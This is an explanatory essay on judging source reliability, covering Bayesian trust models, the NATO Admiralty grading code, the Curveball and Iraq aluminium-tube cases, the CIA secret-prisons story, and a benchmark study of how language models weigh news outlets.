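Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that, in this model, trust rises if the prior is above *a* and falls if it is below. A surprising claim can therefore increase trust if an unreliable source would hardly ever make it. If *a* were 10%, perhaps because the newspaper had named an unlikely successor, the first reader's trust would rise to 67%.

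### How opposed readers come to trust opposed sources

Now suppose a broadcaster that both readers also trust at 50% reports that the minister is staying. The two reports cancel out, and the readers return to 20% and 80%. Their trust in the sources doesn't return to where it started:

| After both reports | Reader with a 20% prior | Reader with an 80% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of resignation | 20% | 80% |
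| Trust in the newspaper | 13% | 53% |
| Trust in the broadcaster | 53% | 13% |

A month later, the newspaper reports that the government will call an early election and the broadcaster reports that it won't. Both readers had thought an early election was as likely as not. If they assume that a reliable source is reliable on every subject, the first reader now puts the chance of an early election at 30% and the second at 70%, solely because they had disagreed earlier about a minister.

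Both readers applied Bayes' rule correctly, and neither wanted a particular answer. Henderson and Gebharter prove that in this model a single report cannot move two readers' beliefs about a claim in opposite directions, though it can do this to their trust in the source. Their beliefs about the claim can move apart only if the reports conflict and the readers began with different levels of trust in the sources.

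They are cautious about applying the model to the best-known experiment on polarisation, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies with opposite conclusions and each side became more convinced. The participants apparently lacked the prior reasons that news readers usually have for trusting one source more than another, so the model predicts no polarisation there.

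### Should plausibility count against a source?

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compare two ways of estimating a source's reliability. In outcome-based updating, a reader relies on the source's track record, while in belief-based updating, the reader checks the source's claims against what they already believe. Experiments by Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, suggest that belief-based updating comes naturally to people. For example, most of us trust a stranger less if they say that the Earth is flat.

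The main objection to updating trust after each report is that it can count the same evidence twice. A report changes the reader's belief, the new belief changes their trust in the source, and that trust affects how they weigh the source's next report on the same question. Suppose the newspaper reports that the minister is resigning and the next day reports that the minister is staying. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, a source that contradicts itself can't be reliable, so a reader who started out 20% confident that the minister is resigning should return to 20%. A reader who updates one report at a time, using each new level of trust as the next starting point, ends at 29%, or at 26% if the reports come in the opposite order.

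Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, tested whether such updating makes readers more accurate. Simulated readers received ten reports from one source about a single claim. Some updated their trust after each report, using either the Bovens and Hartmann model or one by the philosopher Erik Olsson that also allows for sources who are usually wrong. Others assumed throughout that the source was right about two-thirds of the time. With no prior knowledge of the claim, the readers who updated were hardly more accurate than those who didn't. None of them coped with a source that was usually wrong, because they began by trusting it slightly. Its early false reports changed their beliefs, which made later false reports seem plausible.

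In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) put Olsson's readers into networks of 30, 60 and 90. In each round, a reader had a 10% chance of receiving evidence directly from the world and, if it was more than 80% sure of its view, a 25% chance of telling its neighbours what it thought. They called a network polarised if, after 50 rounds, at least one reader was over 99.9% sure the claim was true and another was over 99.9% sure it was false.

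Again, updating trust made little difference to accuracy but increased polarisation. Communication also increased polarisation, and the two together could increase it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Polarisation grew with the size of the network. But readers who talked to each other could polarise even when their trust was fixed, so belief-based trust updating isn't the only cause. All of these simulated readers also treated their neighbours as independent sources, which is the same mistake as counting three copies of a story as three reports.

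The same researchers partly defend belief-based updating in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019). Readers who communicated and updated their trust approached the truth faster at first than those who communicated with fixed trust. The fixed-trust readers later caught up, and they overtook the updaters when the evidence was right only 66% of the time. By then, some networks of updaters had split into stable camps, because a reader who distrusts a source enough treats its reports as evidence for the opposite.

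A better defence is that the reader may have good reason to find a claim implausible. When Merdes and colleagues gave their simulated readers the true base rate of the claim as a prior, those using Olsson's model judged sources much better, especially when the base rate was close to 0% or 100%. They also coped better with sources that were usually wrong. But the gains in accuracy were limited, and with very reliable sources these readers sometimes did worse because they relied too much on the base rate.

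It also matters which claims the reader applies the revised trust to. Merdes and colleagues argue that a reader can avoid double counting by assessing all the reports on a claim together from the original priors, but that the revised trust then plays no part in judging that claim. The reader can still use it for later claims, as in the election example, where it helped or harmed depending on how good the readers' original priors were. A reader who doubts the newspaper because few ministers resign in any given month is drawing on resolved cases. But if the reader doubts it because the broadcaster said the opposite, and then gives the newspaper's report on the same resignation less weight, the reader is using the broadcaster's report twice.

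## How intelligence services grade sources and reports

An intelligence officer who takes a report from an informant usually passes it to an analyst who will never meet the informant. The officer withholds the informant's name, as a newspaper does with an anonymous source, but attaches a grade such as B2 so the analyst knows how someone closer to the source judged the source and the claim. The grades come from the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted.

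### A letter for the source and a number for the claim

Graders base the letter mainly on how often the source has been right before, and the number on how well the claim fits everything else they know.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
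| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A US Army field manual, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence source and information reliability*, describes the letter grades more fully. An A source leaves no doubt about "authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency" and has a history of complete reliability. C and D sources have both provided valid information in the past and differ only in that a C source raises "doubts" and a D source "significant doubts".

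F and 6 come last on their scales, but a grade of F6 means that the grader doesn't know whether to believe the report, rather than that the grader disbelieves it. An F source "may or may not be reliable", whereas an E source has a history of false information. A NATO standard from 2003 reserves 6 for claims so new that the grader has nothing to compare them with.

NATO tells graders to judge the letter and the number independently, and Bayes' rule shows why this is useful. If the number reflects only what the grader knows from elsewhere, it can serve as the prior, and the letter can serve as a rough likelihood ratio. If the other evidence puts the chance of a minister's resignation at 20%, and a report from this source has a likelihood ratio of 4, the analyst should raise the chance to 50%. But if the grader was impressed by the source and chose a number that already means 50%, an analyst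 who then allows for the letter will count the source twice and reach 80%.

### Grading the resignation report

An intelligence officer might give three versions of the resignation story these grades:

- **B2:** An official whose tips have mostly been accurate for years says that the minister will resign. This fits the minister's bad month, but nobody else has confirmed it.
- **D1:** An official from a rival faction, with a poor record, says the same thing. The minister's secretary, who has never spoken to this official, separately says that she typed the resignation letter.
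- **F6:** A first-time source says that a minister in a newly formed foreign government will resign. The officer knows nothing about the source or the minister.

D1 may look contradictory, but unreliable people sometimes tell the truth, and here the secretary provides most of the evidence.

A newspaper reader would have to give almost every unnamed source an F, even if the reporter would privately give the same person a B. The reader can seldom justify a 6, though, because they can compare the claim with the minister's troubles and the usual rate of resignations. An analyst who knows how often first-time sources have been right can use that rate as a starting estimate, even for a source graded F.

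The code is awkward to apply to the denial from the minister's office. The 2003 standard gives a 5 to information that "positively contradicts previously reported information". Taken literally, the rule gives the 5 to whichever came second, the leak or the denial.

### How officers use the grades

In practice, officers rarely give mixed grades such as D1. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an army field exercise in which 87% of the grades were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74% of the grades. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the official letter about one time in seven and with the official number about half the time. A flow chart that led them through the decision didn't help.

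Matching pairs can be correct, since reliable sources tell the truth more often. But a system that gives three-quarters of reports the same grade does little to separate good reports from bad ones.

Samet, who worked for a US Army research institute, tested how 37 captains understood the grades, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted the number from a report, and estimated how likely each number was given the letter. Ten captains considered all six numbers equally likely whatever the letter. The other 27 expected the number to match the letter, so that a report from a C source would most likely be graded 3.

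Another task presented two camps, one of which the enemy was about to attack. One report named the first camp and another named the second, and the captains saw only the two grades, for example A3 and C1. They chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. They then estimated how likely an attack would be after a report with each grade. These are their average answers:

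| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

On average, moving from A to E lowered the estimate by 28 percentage points, while moving from 1 to 5 lowered it by 61. The captains thought a confirmed claim from an unreliable source was twice as likely to be true as an improbable claim from a completely reliable one.

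The captains' individual estimates varied widely around these averages. When they saw only the words "fairly reliable", their estimates ranged from 40% to 80%, and "possibly true" produced the same range. They agreed much more on the order of the grades. Samet compared how each pair of captains ranked the 25 combinations, and the average correlation was .89.

Asked afterwards, 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly judge the source and the claim separately.

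### Do people read the same grade the same way twice?

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed six grades, without any actual reports, to each of 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one about trustworthiness.

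The wording of the question affected which half of the grade people relied on. The analysts rated E1 information as more accurate than A5 information, as Samet's captains would have, but also as less trustworthy. Although the question was about the information, the word "trustworthy" seems to have made them think about the source. The analysts' accuracy ratings showed no clear difference for milder conflicts, such as A3 against C1, and the public's showed none for any of the three pairs tested.

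The results on repeatability are harder to interpret because they depend on how errors are scored. In 2023, David Mandel, one of the study's co-authors, and other colleagues reported that analysts were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted. Those experiments included only 57 analysts, and their scoring rule tended to give lower errors for ratings near 0 or 100, where matching grades such as A1 and E5 usually fall. Kelly and colleagues instead used a rule that mildly penalises extreme ratings, and found that partly conflicting grades such as A3 had the lowest errors in both groups. When they applied this rule to the 2023 data, average errors were .20 for partly conflicting grades, .23 for strongly conflicting ones and .30 for matching ones.

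A fairer test is to compare grades that all receive middling ratings. In the 2023 data, the error was .16 for the matching grade C3, and .21 and .24 for the conflicting grades A5 and E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades may be harder to use consistently, but the evidence is weak. Because the grades came without reports, these experiments can't show whether the ratings were correct.

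### What is wrong with the code, and what could replace it

Mandel and Daniel Irwin published a broader critique of such systems in 2019. They argued, among other things, that the words are vague, and Samet's results with the captains support this. When an officer writes "fairly reliable" to mean 75%, a reader may take it to mean 45%.

They also object that a single letter treats a source as equally reliable on every subject. An official in the finance ministry may always be right about the budget but know only gossip about resignations. Samet had suggested keeping separate records for different kinds of information from the same source.

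The letter also combines a source's motive with their access to the information. A truthful official who wasn't in the room and a well-placed liar might both get a D, but a reporter should treat them differently. The official may be able to say who was in the room. The liar probably knows the answer but can't be trusted to give it, so the reporter needs documents or a source with a different interest in the matter.

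A rating of 1 depends on confirmation from other reports, but these may share a source with the report being graded. The Army manual calls for independent confirmation, but the grader may not know where the other reports came from. Samet raised a related problem, in which a few sources confirm each other about something highly improbable and their agreement alone is enough to earn the story a 1.

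Irwin and Mandel propose replacing the grades with a numerical probability that the information is accurate. The people who collect reports would estimate it together with the analysts, using a list of questions suited to the case, and revise it as new information arrives. Irwin and Mandel have since suggested combining estimates from several people.

Samet had also recommended a single probability, based on the source's record, other reports and the situation. He foresaw that these probabilities would be useful only if they were well calibrated, which is equally true of a language model's. He thought officers would need training with feedback to calibrate their estimates.

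Another researcher, Benjamin Icard, keeps two dimensions but makes the claim's credibility the main one and adjusts it for the source's reliability. His scheme sorts messages into nine classes, according to whether the source is honest, imprecise or dishonest and whether the content is true, false or indeterminate. The classes distinguish dishonest sources from imprecise ones, which a reliability grade of E does not.

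There is still a case for the old code. Pangearesearch points out in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* that an analyst who sees B2 learns that the source has a strong record, the claim fits other reporting, and nobody has independently confirmed it. A probability of 80% conveys none of this. If the source turns out to have lied, an analyst who has only the 80% can't tell how much of that estimate depended on the source. The captains also agreed on the order of the grades, which suggests that the code is good enough for deciding which report to read first. When Samet asked what a new single scale should contain, 18 of the 37 wanted both words and numbers, more than wanted either alone.

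### Curveball

The intelligence on Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 invasion shows the risk of accepting a plausible claim without checking its source. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball" had defected and claimed that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to make such weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. The CIA couldn't question him.

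An official US commission that investigated the failure found in 2005 that the Pentagon officers who passed on Curveball's reports made no attempt to check him, because they thought judging the contents was the analysts' job. The analysts found the reports detailed, technically plausible and consistent with earlier intelligence. This gave them grounds to assign the Admiralty code's number, which grades the credibility of the information, but little basis for its letter, which grades the reliability of the source.

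The US agencies' joint assessment of October 2002 dropped this distinction and described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies considered "credible". According to the commission, the word apparently meant only that his technical descriptions were plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought it meant that he was reliable.

The assessment also attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and two other sources had supplied one each. The assessment drew on a fourth source, although US intelligence had identified that source's reporting as fabricated months earlier.

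Curveball also had something to gain. In December 2002, a CIA officer wrote that he had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement and less helpful once he no longer did. She suspected he was embellishing. This doesn't prove he lied, because a defector with real secrets would also have used them to get help. But a representative of the foreign service handling him had told a CIA division chief that autumn that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if asked officially.

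Physical evidence also cast doubt on Curveball's account. Images of one site showed a wall across the path he said the mobile trailers used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. If they thought a wall was equally likely whether or not Curveball was telling the truth, the images had a likelihood ratio of 1 and couldn't count against him. The commission found that analysts often explained away inconvenient evidence about Iraq in this way.

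The CIA officer argued at a meeting in December that the supposed confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to the site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. An analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst's view prevailed, and nobody passed the doubts on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, before he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003.

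There were no mobile weapons laboratories. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, a CIA analyst in Iraq reported serious doubts about Curveball later in 2003. The agency was reluctant to admit that he was a fabricator, partly because of how this would look to its own leaders.

A grading code with separate entries for the source's record, access and motive would have made it harder to present him as reliable on the basis of a technically plausible story, though it wouldn't have made the agencies listen to the officer who doubted him.

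### What a language model could borrow

Intelligence services in the United States already require something like these separate entries. The software company Babel Street quotes a US standard under which every citation needs a short narrative of "factors that affect or indicate the quality or credibility of a single source". A model could keep a similar record for the resignation story, which would also make it assess the source before answering the user:

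| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source's record | Unknown |
| Access | Unknown, since "a government official" doesn't show how this person knows |
| Motive | Unknown, but could belong to a faction that wants the minister out |
| Content | Fits the minister's bad month, but the minister's office denies it |
| Other reports | Two outlets cite unnamed officials, possibly the same person |

The model needs to be able to write "unknown" so that it doesn't have to guess or count missing information against the source. It can still estimate a probability. In the earlier example of 100 reports, 80% of those from people close to the events came true, but only 20% of those from gossips. The two groups were the same size, so a model that can't tell which one the official belongs to should start from 50%. If the newspaper later adds that the official has read the resignation letter, the model can update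 the access field and raise its estimate to about 80%.

The final probability should replace the letter and number, but the model should keep the fields so that it can revise the estimate. It should base its probabilities on how often reports with the same entries have proved true, not on a table like Samet's, which records what 37 captains thought the grades meant.

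## Two contested stories worked through

On 8 September 2002, the New York Times reported on its front page that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear bombs. On 2 November 2005, the Washington Post reported that the CIA was hiding al-Qaeda suspects in secret prisons abroad. Both papers relied on unnamed officials whose claims readers had no way to check. The first story turned out to be wrong and the second right. A reader could have estimated the probability that each story was true by considering the sources' record, access and motive, the story's content, and other reports, using only what was public the day it ran.

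### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had tried to buy the tubes. The contested claim was that it wanted them for centrifuges, so the prior should be the probability a reader would give that claim after learning only about the attempted purchase. Iraq's history was a reason for suspicion, because inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that it had been much closer to a bomb than US intelligence had thought, and they had now been out of the country for almost four years. But strong aluminium tubes have other uses, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican senator, had said that the CIA had "absolutely no evidence" that Iraq had nuclear weapons or soon would. Hagel was talking about finished weapons, so he could have been right even if Iraq was buying parts. A prior of 40% seems reasonable.

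The reporters' track record was little help in judging the tubes story in September 2002, because the Times did not list the 16 Iraq articles it had come to doubt until 2004. Judith Miller, one of the story's two reporters, wrote or co-wrote ten of them, according to PBS's *The New York Times WMD Coverage*.

The attributions were weak. They referred to "Bush administration officials" and "a senior administration official" without naming a department or explaining how these people knew. On the technical question, the officials were passing on somebody else's judgement. They told the paper that the tubes' dimensions had persuaded "American intelligence experts", but readers couldn't tell which experts or whether others disagreed.

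In *The Times and Iraq* (2004), the editors of The New York Times later admitted that they had buried hints of doubt 1,700 words into a 3,600-word article. Barstow, Broad and Gerth (2004), who investigated the affair for the same newspaper in *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, wrote that the article gave "no hint of a debate". Both descriptions are fair, because a reader who got that far would have learned that the tubes might have other uses, but not that government experts had been arguing about this for more than a year.

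The officials also had an obvious motive. The administration was trying to persuade Congress and the United Nations to act against Iraq, and the article mentioned that hard-liners planned to declassify intelligence to make their case. The officials seemed to risk little by talking, because the vice president discussed the same intelligence on television that morning.

Suppose officials would make this claim with probability 0.8 if Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, and with probability 0.4 if it wanted them for something else. The second figure is lower because an expert might have stopped a false claim before it reached a reporter, but it is still substantial because an administration arguing for war would be inclined to put the worst interpretation on an ambiguous purchase. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the reader's estimate from 40% to 57%.

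All of this holds even if nobody lied. Michael Gordon, Miller's co-author, argued in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books that key officials "appear to have deceived themselves". Self-deception is as much a problem for readers as the dishonest motives discussed earlier, because it also makes officials more likely to say something false.

### How the story became its own confirmation

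On the morning the story appeared, Vice President Dick Cheney was a guest on NBC News' *Meet the Press* (2002). Asked about the tubes, he replied, "There's a story in The New York Times this morning." He said he didn't want to talk about specific intelligence sources, but it was "now public" that Iraq had been trying to buy them. A few minutes later he said he knew "with absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment to enrich uranium for a weapon.

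Colin Powell, the secretary of state, made the same case on another channel, citing "reporting just this morning", according to Scoop's transcript, *Powell IV ON Fox News Sunday*. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". By the next day, the government's news service, USINFO (2002), was reporting that Powell had "pointed to recent reports". Anyone who read only that would not have known that the reports came from administration officials.

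A viewer might have counted the newspaper, Cheney, Powell and Rice as four sources. Four independent reports with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 16 and raise the estimate to 91%. But all of them came from the same administration, with the same intelligence and interest, so the estimate should have stayed close to 57%. A second newspaper didn't add much either, because the story in Deseret News' *U.S. says Saddam's closing in on N-arms* matched the one in the Times almost word for word.

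Barstow and colleagues note that Cheney usually refused to comment on secret intelligence and had a history of criticising officials who disclosed it. His willingness to discuss this story in the interviews suggests that the White House welcomed the leak. If so, the sources were probably promoting a policy and had little to fear from their superiors, which is a reason to lower the ratio slightly.

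### What should have changed the reader's mind

The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, had doubted the CIA's theory since April 2001. Within weeks its experts had found a better explanation. Iraq already made small rockets from tubes of the same alloy and size, 81 millimetres across with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. The CIA's analysts thought the tubes matched a centrifuge designed in the 1950s, but the centrifuge's inventor, Gernot Zippe, told the Energy Department that the walls of his tubes were no more than 1.1 millimetres thick.

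The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a Washington arms-control group, reported that the CIA took the size of the order as a sign that Iraq was planning tens of thousands of centrifuges. But Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes, and in 1996 it already had about 66,000 of the kind used in rockets. A large order was likely under either theory, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Readers first heard of the dispute on 13 September, in the sixth paragraph of a Times article on page A13. One unnamed official called it a "footnote, not a split", and another claimed that the best nuclear scientists agreed with the CIA. The day before, David Albright, the institute's president, had spent hours explaining the experts' doubts to Miller. On the day the article appeared, the Energy Department forbade its employees to discuss the tubes with reporters, so their silence was no sign that they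 agreed with the CIA.

The journalist Michael Massing, replying to Gordon in The New York Review of Books, suggests that the Times's dismissive treatment may also have put off experts who might otherwise have talked to the paper. Reporters at Knight Ridder, a newspaper group that had written about the dissent, began getting calls from people eager to talk. So two outlets can hear from quite different sources because of what they have already published.

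By October, the Washington Post had run a short article on the experts' doubts, and the US agencies had acknowledged in the public version of their joint assessment that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. If such a dispute was twice as likely to surface if the tubes weren't for centrifuges, the estimate falls from 57% back to 40%.

In January 2003, after inspectors had returned to Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. The agency had far better access than a newspaper reader and wasn't campaigning for the war, but it had badly underestimated Iraq before 1991, and Iraq might have fooled it again. If the agency was five times as likely to reach this conclusion when the tubes were for rockets as when they weren't, the estimate falls to 12%. The Times put its article about the challenge on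 page A10, though its editors later thought it might have belonged on the front page. Warrick (2003) reported the weaknesses in the case on the front page of the Washington Post later that month.

These figures apply only to the tubes. In *Iraq* (2002), an internal note from that September, the Energy Department's Office of Intelligence judged that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons but that other signs pointed to a revived nuclear programme. Gordon makes a similar point in his own defence, and it is a good reason to give the claim about the tubes and the claim about the programme separate probabilities. Both claims proved false. Eighteen months after the invasion, investigators had found neither hidden centrifuges nor a revived programme.

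According to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available to US intelligence had pointed to rockets. A press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004) describes a "layering effect", in which analysts built on earlier judgements without carrying forward their uncertainty. Cheney likewise dropped the uncertainty in public, turning CIA wording such as "suggested" and "could mean" into "absolute certainty". The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the agencies' exaggerations, although its vice chairman said members disagreed about this.

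### The CIA's secret prisons

Priest (2005) revealed the prison network in the Washington Post story *Debate Is Growing Within Agency About Legality and Morality of Overseas System*. The story claimed that the CIA ran secret prisons abroad and that it was using a Soviet-era compound in Eastern Europe. These two claims deserve different priors.

The first claim was already plausible. *Secret World of U.S. Interrogation* (Priest and Stephens, 2004) had described a secret American interrogation centre in Kabul. On the day the new story came out, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Washington Post Tiptoes Into a Black Hole* (2005) noted that people had been speculating for years about sites in Afghanistan and Thailand. A prior of 60% seems cautious enough. The claim about Eastern Europe was new, and the host countries were democracies whose own laws probably forbade such prisons, so a prior of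 15% suits it better.

Priest's attribution lines were more informative than those in the tubes story. She cited "U.S. and foreign officials familiar with the arrangement" and, for the wider network, current and former intelligence officials and diplomats from three continents. People working for different governments are less likely to be repeating a single colleague's mistake. She also told readers what her sources did not know. One former officer knew about the programme but not where the prisons were, and the figure of more than 100 prisoners was a rough estimate from people who admitted their information was incomplete.

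Some of these sources probably wanted to stop the programme, since CIA officers had been arguing for two years that it was unsustainable. That could have tempted them to exaggerate. But they risked being fired or prosecuted for revealing a covert operation that the White House wanted to protect. Other intelligence officials defended the programme to Priest, arguing that the CIA needed to hold suspects for as long as necessary. People on both sides therefore took the prisons' existence for granted.

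The best evidence that the prisons existed was the government's request that the Post not name the Eastern European countries. The Post withheld the names because senior US officials had argued that publishing them could disrupt counterterrorism work and expose those countries to retaliation. If the officials had known there were no such prisons, they would more likely have told the newspaper that its story was wrong.

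Even if the programme existed, it was so secret that newspapers might never have learned of it, so suppose the probability of such a report was 0.3 if the claim was true. If the claim was false, officials from several countries would have had to make the same mistake or tell the same lie, and senior officials would have had to ask the Post to protect countries that had nothing to hide. Suppose the probability of the report in that case was 0.02, which gives a likelihood ratio of 15. The estimate then rises from 60% to 96% for the prison network and from 15% to 73% for the Eastern European site.

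The CIA's response on the day hardly changes this. It declined to comment, according to BBC News' *CIA 'running secret terror jails'* (2005), but it might have done so whether or not the story was true. ABC News' *CIA Operates Secret Prison Network* (2005) also adds little. ABC may have found its own sources, since it credited the Post but also attributed details to "former officials". But it gave the same figures as the Post, 100 prisoners of whom 30 were major suspects, so it is safer not to count it as a second report.

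Within three days, countries across Eastern Europe had denied the story and the US government had not, as NPR's *Secret CIA Prisons Raise Human Rights Concerns* (2005) pointed out. The denials were weak evidence against it, because a host government would have broken its own laws and so would deny the story as firmly as an innocent government would. Its spokesman might have been sincere, since Priest reported that usually only the president and a few intelligence officers in each country knew. The US government's silence was somewhat more informative, because a government that could truthfully deny such a damaging story had a reason to do so. If silence was 1.5 times as likely when the story was true as when it was false, the estimate for Eastern Europe rises from 73% to 80%.

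In September 2006 President George W. Bush acknowledged that the CIA had held suspects in secret prisons outside the United States. This was strong evidence because it came from the government that had been hiding the prisons. Bush didn't say where they were, so a reader should have become almost certain that the prisons existed but only somewhat more confident that any were in Eastern Europe. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2014 that Poland had hosted one of them.

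### Halving and doubling the least certain number

In both stories, the hardest number to estimate is the probability that the report would have appeared if the claim were false. This table shows the estimates on the day of publication, and what happens to them if that probability is half or twice as large:

| | Tubes for centrifuges | CIA prison network | Site in Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
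| Prior | 40% | 60% | 15% |
| Probability of report if true | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of report if false | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Estimate | 57% | 96% | 73% |
| Estimate if 0.4 or 0.02 is halved | 73% | 98% | 84% |
| Estimate if 0.4 or 0.02 is doubled | 40% | 92% | 57% |

The estimate for the prison network barely changes, so a reader could have been confident in it without settling on an exact number. The tubes estimate ranges from 40%, where the story adds nothing to the prior, to 73%. The lower end of the range is probably more realistic for Eastern Europe, because a source could know about the network and still be wrong about the location.

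Later evidence can make the original uncertainty less important. A reader who gave the tubes claim a 73% probability in September 2002 should have lowered it to 21% by the end of January 2003, given the experts' dissent and the IAEA's findings. A reader who started at 40% should have lowered it to 6%, so both should have thought the claim unlikely by then.

Hindsight affects all of these numbers. Choosing 0.4 for the tubes is easy now that we know the officials were wrong. A reader in 2002 who couldn't imagine a government building a case for war on disputed evidence might have chosen 0.1, which gives an estimate of 84%. Hindsight also influenced the choice of stories, since both are famous partly because of how they turned out.

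Two stories are too few to show whether the method works. On the day of publication, it gave the false claim about the tubes a probability slightly above 50%. Even putting both stories on the right side of 50% would have been weak evidence, because coin tosses would do that one time in four. A proper test would need estimates for hundreds of stories, recorded before anyone knew the outcomes. Asking a language model to judge these two stories now wouldn't be a fair test either, because it has probably read how they ended.

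## Do language models give more weight to reliable sources?

Researchers studying how models weigh sources need questions whose answers the models are less likely to have memorised than the outcome of a famous news story. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked models for numbers, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. After a model answered, they told it that a named news website had given a different figure and asked, "What do you think now?" A model that weighs sources should change its answer more when the website is reliable.

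### The Learn2Discern test

The Learn2Discern benchmark has 4,248 questions from trivia collections, real web searches, a long-running survey of American opinion and World Bank statistics. Each figure attributed to a website is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, so about one in five is correct. The 132 websites are all news outlets, with equal numbers of more and less reliable ones at each of three levels of popularity. Their reliability scores combine ratings from several organisations that assess news outlets.

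The researchers judge a model by three axioms:

1. It should change its answer more for a more reliable source (source discernment).
2. It should change its answer more when the new figure is closer to the truth than its own (truth discernment).
3. If its first answer was correct, it should keep it when a source contradicts it (correct defence).

In a survey of American chatbot users, between 84% and 96% agreed with each axiom. The second and third require something no model can do on purpose, because it has no access to the truth. A model that is 60% sure of its answer should become less confident when a good source disagrees, even if the answer happens to be right. In effect, these two axioms measure how well a model can distinguish a plausible figure from an implausible one.

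The score for source discernment is a rank correlation:

source discernment = correlation between |second answer − first answer| and the outlet's reliability

A score of 0 means the outlet's reliability had no consistent effect on how far the model moved, and 1 would mean the model always moved further for the more reliable outlet.

### Almost no difference between good and bad outlets

In about 670,000 trials, all 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. These are six of them:

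| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |

The correlation is a harsh measure because it pools questions about percentages with questions about national economies, where any change of answer is likely to be much larger whatever the source. Even a model that weighed sources well would score far below 1. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing two outlets that gave the same figure for the same question. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51% to 52% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance.

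Newer models were better at recognising plausible figures but generally no better at weighing sources. GPT-5 had the best truth discernment of all 13 models, but its source discernment was about half that of the older GPT-4o. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice that a figure can't be right, but judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not supply.

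An outlet's popularity and reliability both had tiny effects on the models, with correlations of 0.07 for popularity and 0.03 for reliability, so the models mostly ignored the outlet. The researchers suspect that popularity had about twice the effect because models have learned to use it as a shortcut for trustworthiness.

One innocent explanation is that the models treated the claim as hearsay, since they had only the user's word that the website had published it. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that the models themselves had found the website's figure in a web search. Source discernment didn't change significantly in either model.

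The models also used outside figures best on the kinds of questions they already answered well. This is discouraging for recent news, about which they have little prior information.

### Knowing which outlets are reliable and acting on it

A model could fail this test because it lacks information about which outlets are reliable, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores, so the models had some information about the outlets' reliability, but not much. The change in a model's answer had a correlation of 0.46 with its own rating, so the answers only partly followed the ratings.

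The 0.46 may be too high. The models saw the outlet's figure before they rated the outlet, so an absurd figure could have lowered both the rating and how much the models changed their answers. That would be belief-based updating, and would not show that the models were using what they knew about the outlet.

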